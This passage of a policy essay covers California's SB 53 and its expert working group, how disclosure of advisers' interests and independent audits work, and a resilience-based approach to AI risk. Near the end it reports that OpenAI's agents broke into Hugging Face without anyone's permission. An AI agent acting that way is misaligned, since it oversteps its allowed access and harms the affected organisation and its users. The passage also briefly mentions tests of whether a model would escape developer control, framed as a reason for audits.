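California produced the clearest case of expert advice that became law. The three advisers Newsom chose when he vetoed SB 1047, including Fei-Fei Li, led a working group that published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June, after taking public comments. The group looked at earlier industries, including tobacco, where companies had known more about the danger than they told the public. It did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It recommended that AI developers disclose how they handle risks and report serious incidents, that outsiders be able to check what they disclose, and that the law protect employees who report problems.

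Senator Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, along these lines. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, crediting the working group's approach and the lessons of SB 1047. It was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, but Newsom signed it that month.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over one causes injury or damage, they generally have 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, so the law doesn't oblige companies to let anyone check the precautions they describe.

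The working group probably mattered more for politics than for ideas, since Wiener had wanted a law all along. Newsom had chosen its members and trusted them, so he could hardly reject a bill that followed their advice. Li's role also shows that legislators should not dismiss an expert for opposing one bill. Most of the recommendations concerned disclosure, which she and Wiener could agree on whatever they each thought about extinction.

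The gap in checking soon became obvious. After the Hugging Face breach, even OpenAI wanted California to go beyond reports. By September 2026 the legislature had passed bills on independent assessors and AI auditors. Lehane endorsed both, but admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of the new bills before the latest jump in AI capabilities.

### Disclosure and testing

Disclosing an expert's interests is cheaper than running an advisory office, but it may do less good than it seems. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose this and about $24 when they did, perhaps because they felt that the listener had fair warning. The volunteers discounted the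 disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the increase.

The House of Representatives asks witnesses from outside government to list federal grants, payments from foreign governments, and any organisation they help to run that has an interest in the hearing. The form has no question about shares, so a professor could advise the House on AI without mentioning a stake in an AI company. Adding one would help. The experiment suggests that committees should then use the answers to decide whom else to call, rather than trust themselves to judge correctly how far to discount the testimony.

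Independent testing can make some testimony unnecessary. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's account of the project to explain why outsiders should evaluate such claims. The same applies to a company's claim that its model is safe. By 15 September 2026, OpenAI supported the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits of the largest developers. The company had not backed such a federal requirement before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

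What auditors report can depend on who chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

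Anthropic's draft bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants the same customer next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the government should assign evaluators to AI companies and have other evaluators repeat some of the tests. Repeat tests matter even more for AI because measuring whether a model would escape its developer's control is harder than measuring smoke. Legislators will still have to rely on judgment for warnings about superintelligence.

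### Preparing without settling the dispute

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer legislators a way to depend less on that judgment. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of California's expert report. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm from AI, the most neglected defence.

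Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they want to test it. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such work and tasks whose answers a computer can check. The autumn's mathematical proofs, which a computer did check, fit that distinction.

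They also notice that many AI company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics share the assumption that superintelligence would overcome every human obstacle. Legislators who accept this can do little except speed AI up or slow it down, but those who doubt it have many more options. For example, one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This would make a biological attack harder with or without AI's help, so a legislator can vote for it without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right.

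This is the most useful advice for a legislator who can't tell which experts to believe, but it has limits. Slow institutions delay the benefits of AI more reliably than they delay attacks. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but OpenAI's agents didn't need anyone's permission to break into Hugging Face. If Hinton is right about superintelligence, screening DNA orders and repairing software would prepare legislators only for the smaller danger. Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest in promoting this approach, since their essay announced a new research organisation devoted to it. They plan to repeat their tests as models improve, so legislators will be able to see whether the chasm remains.
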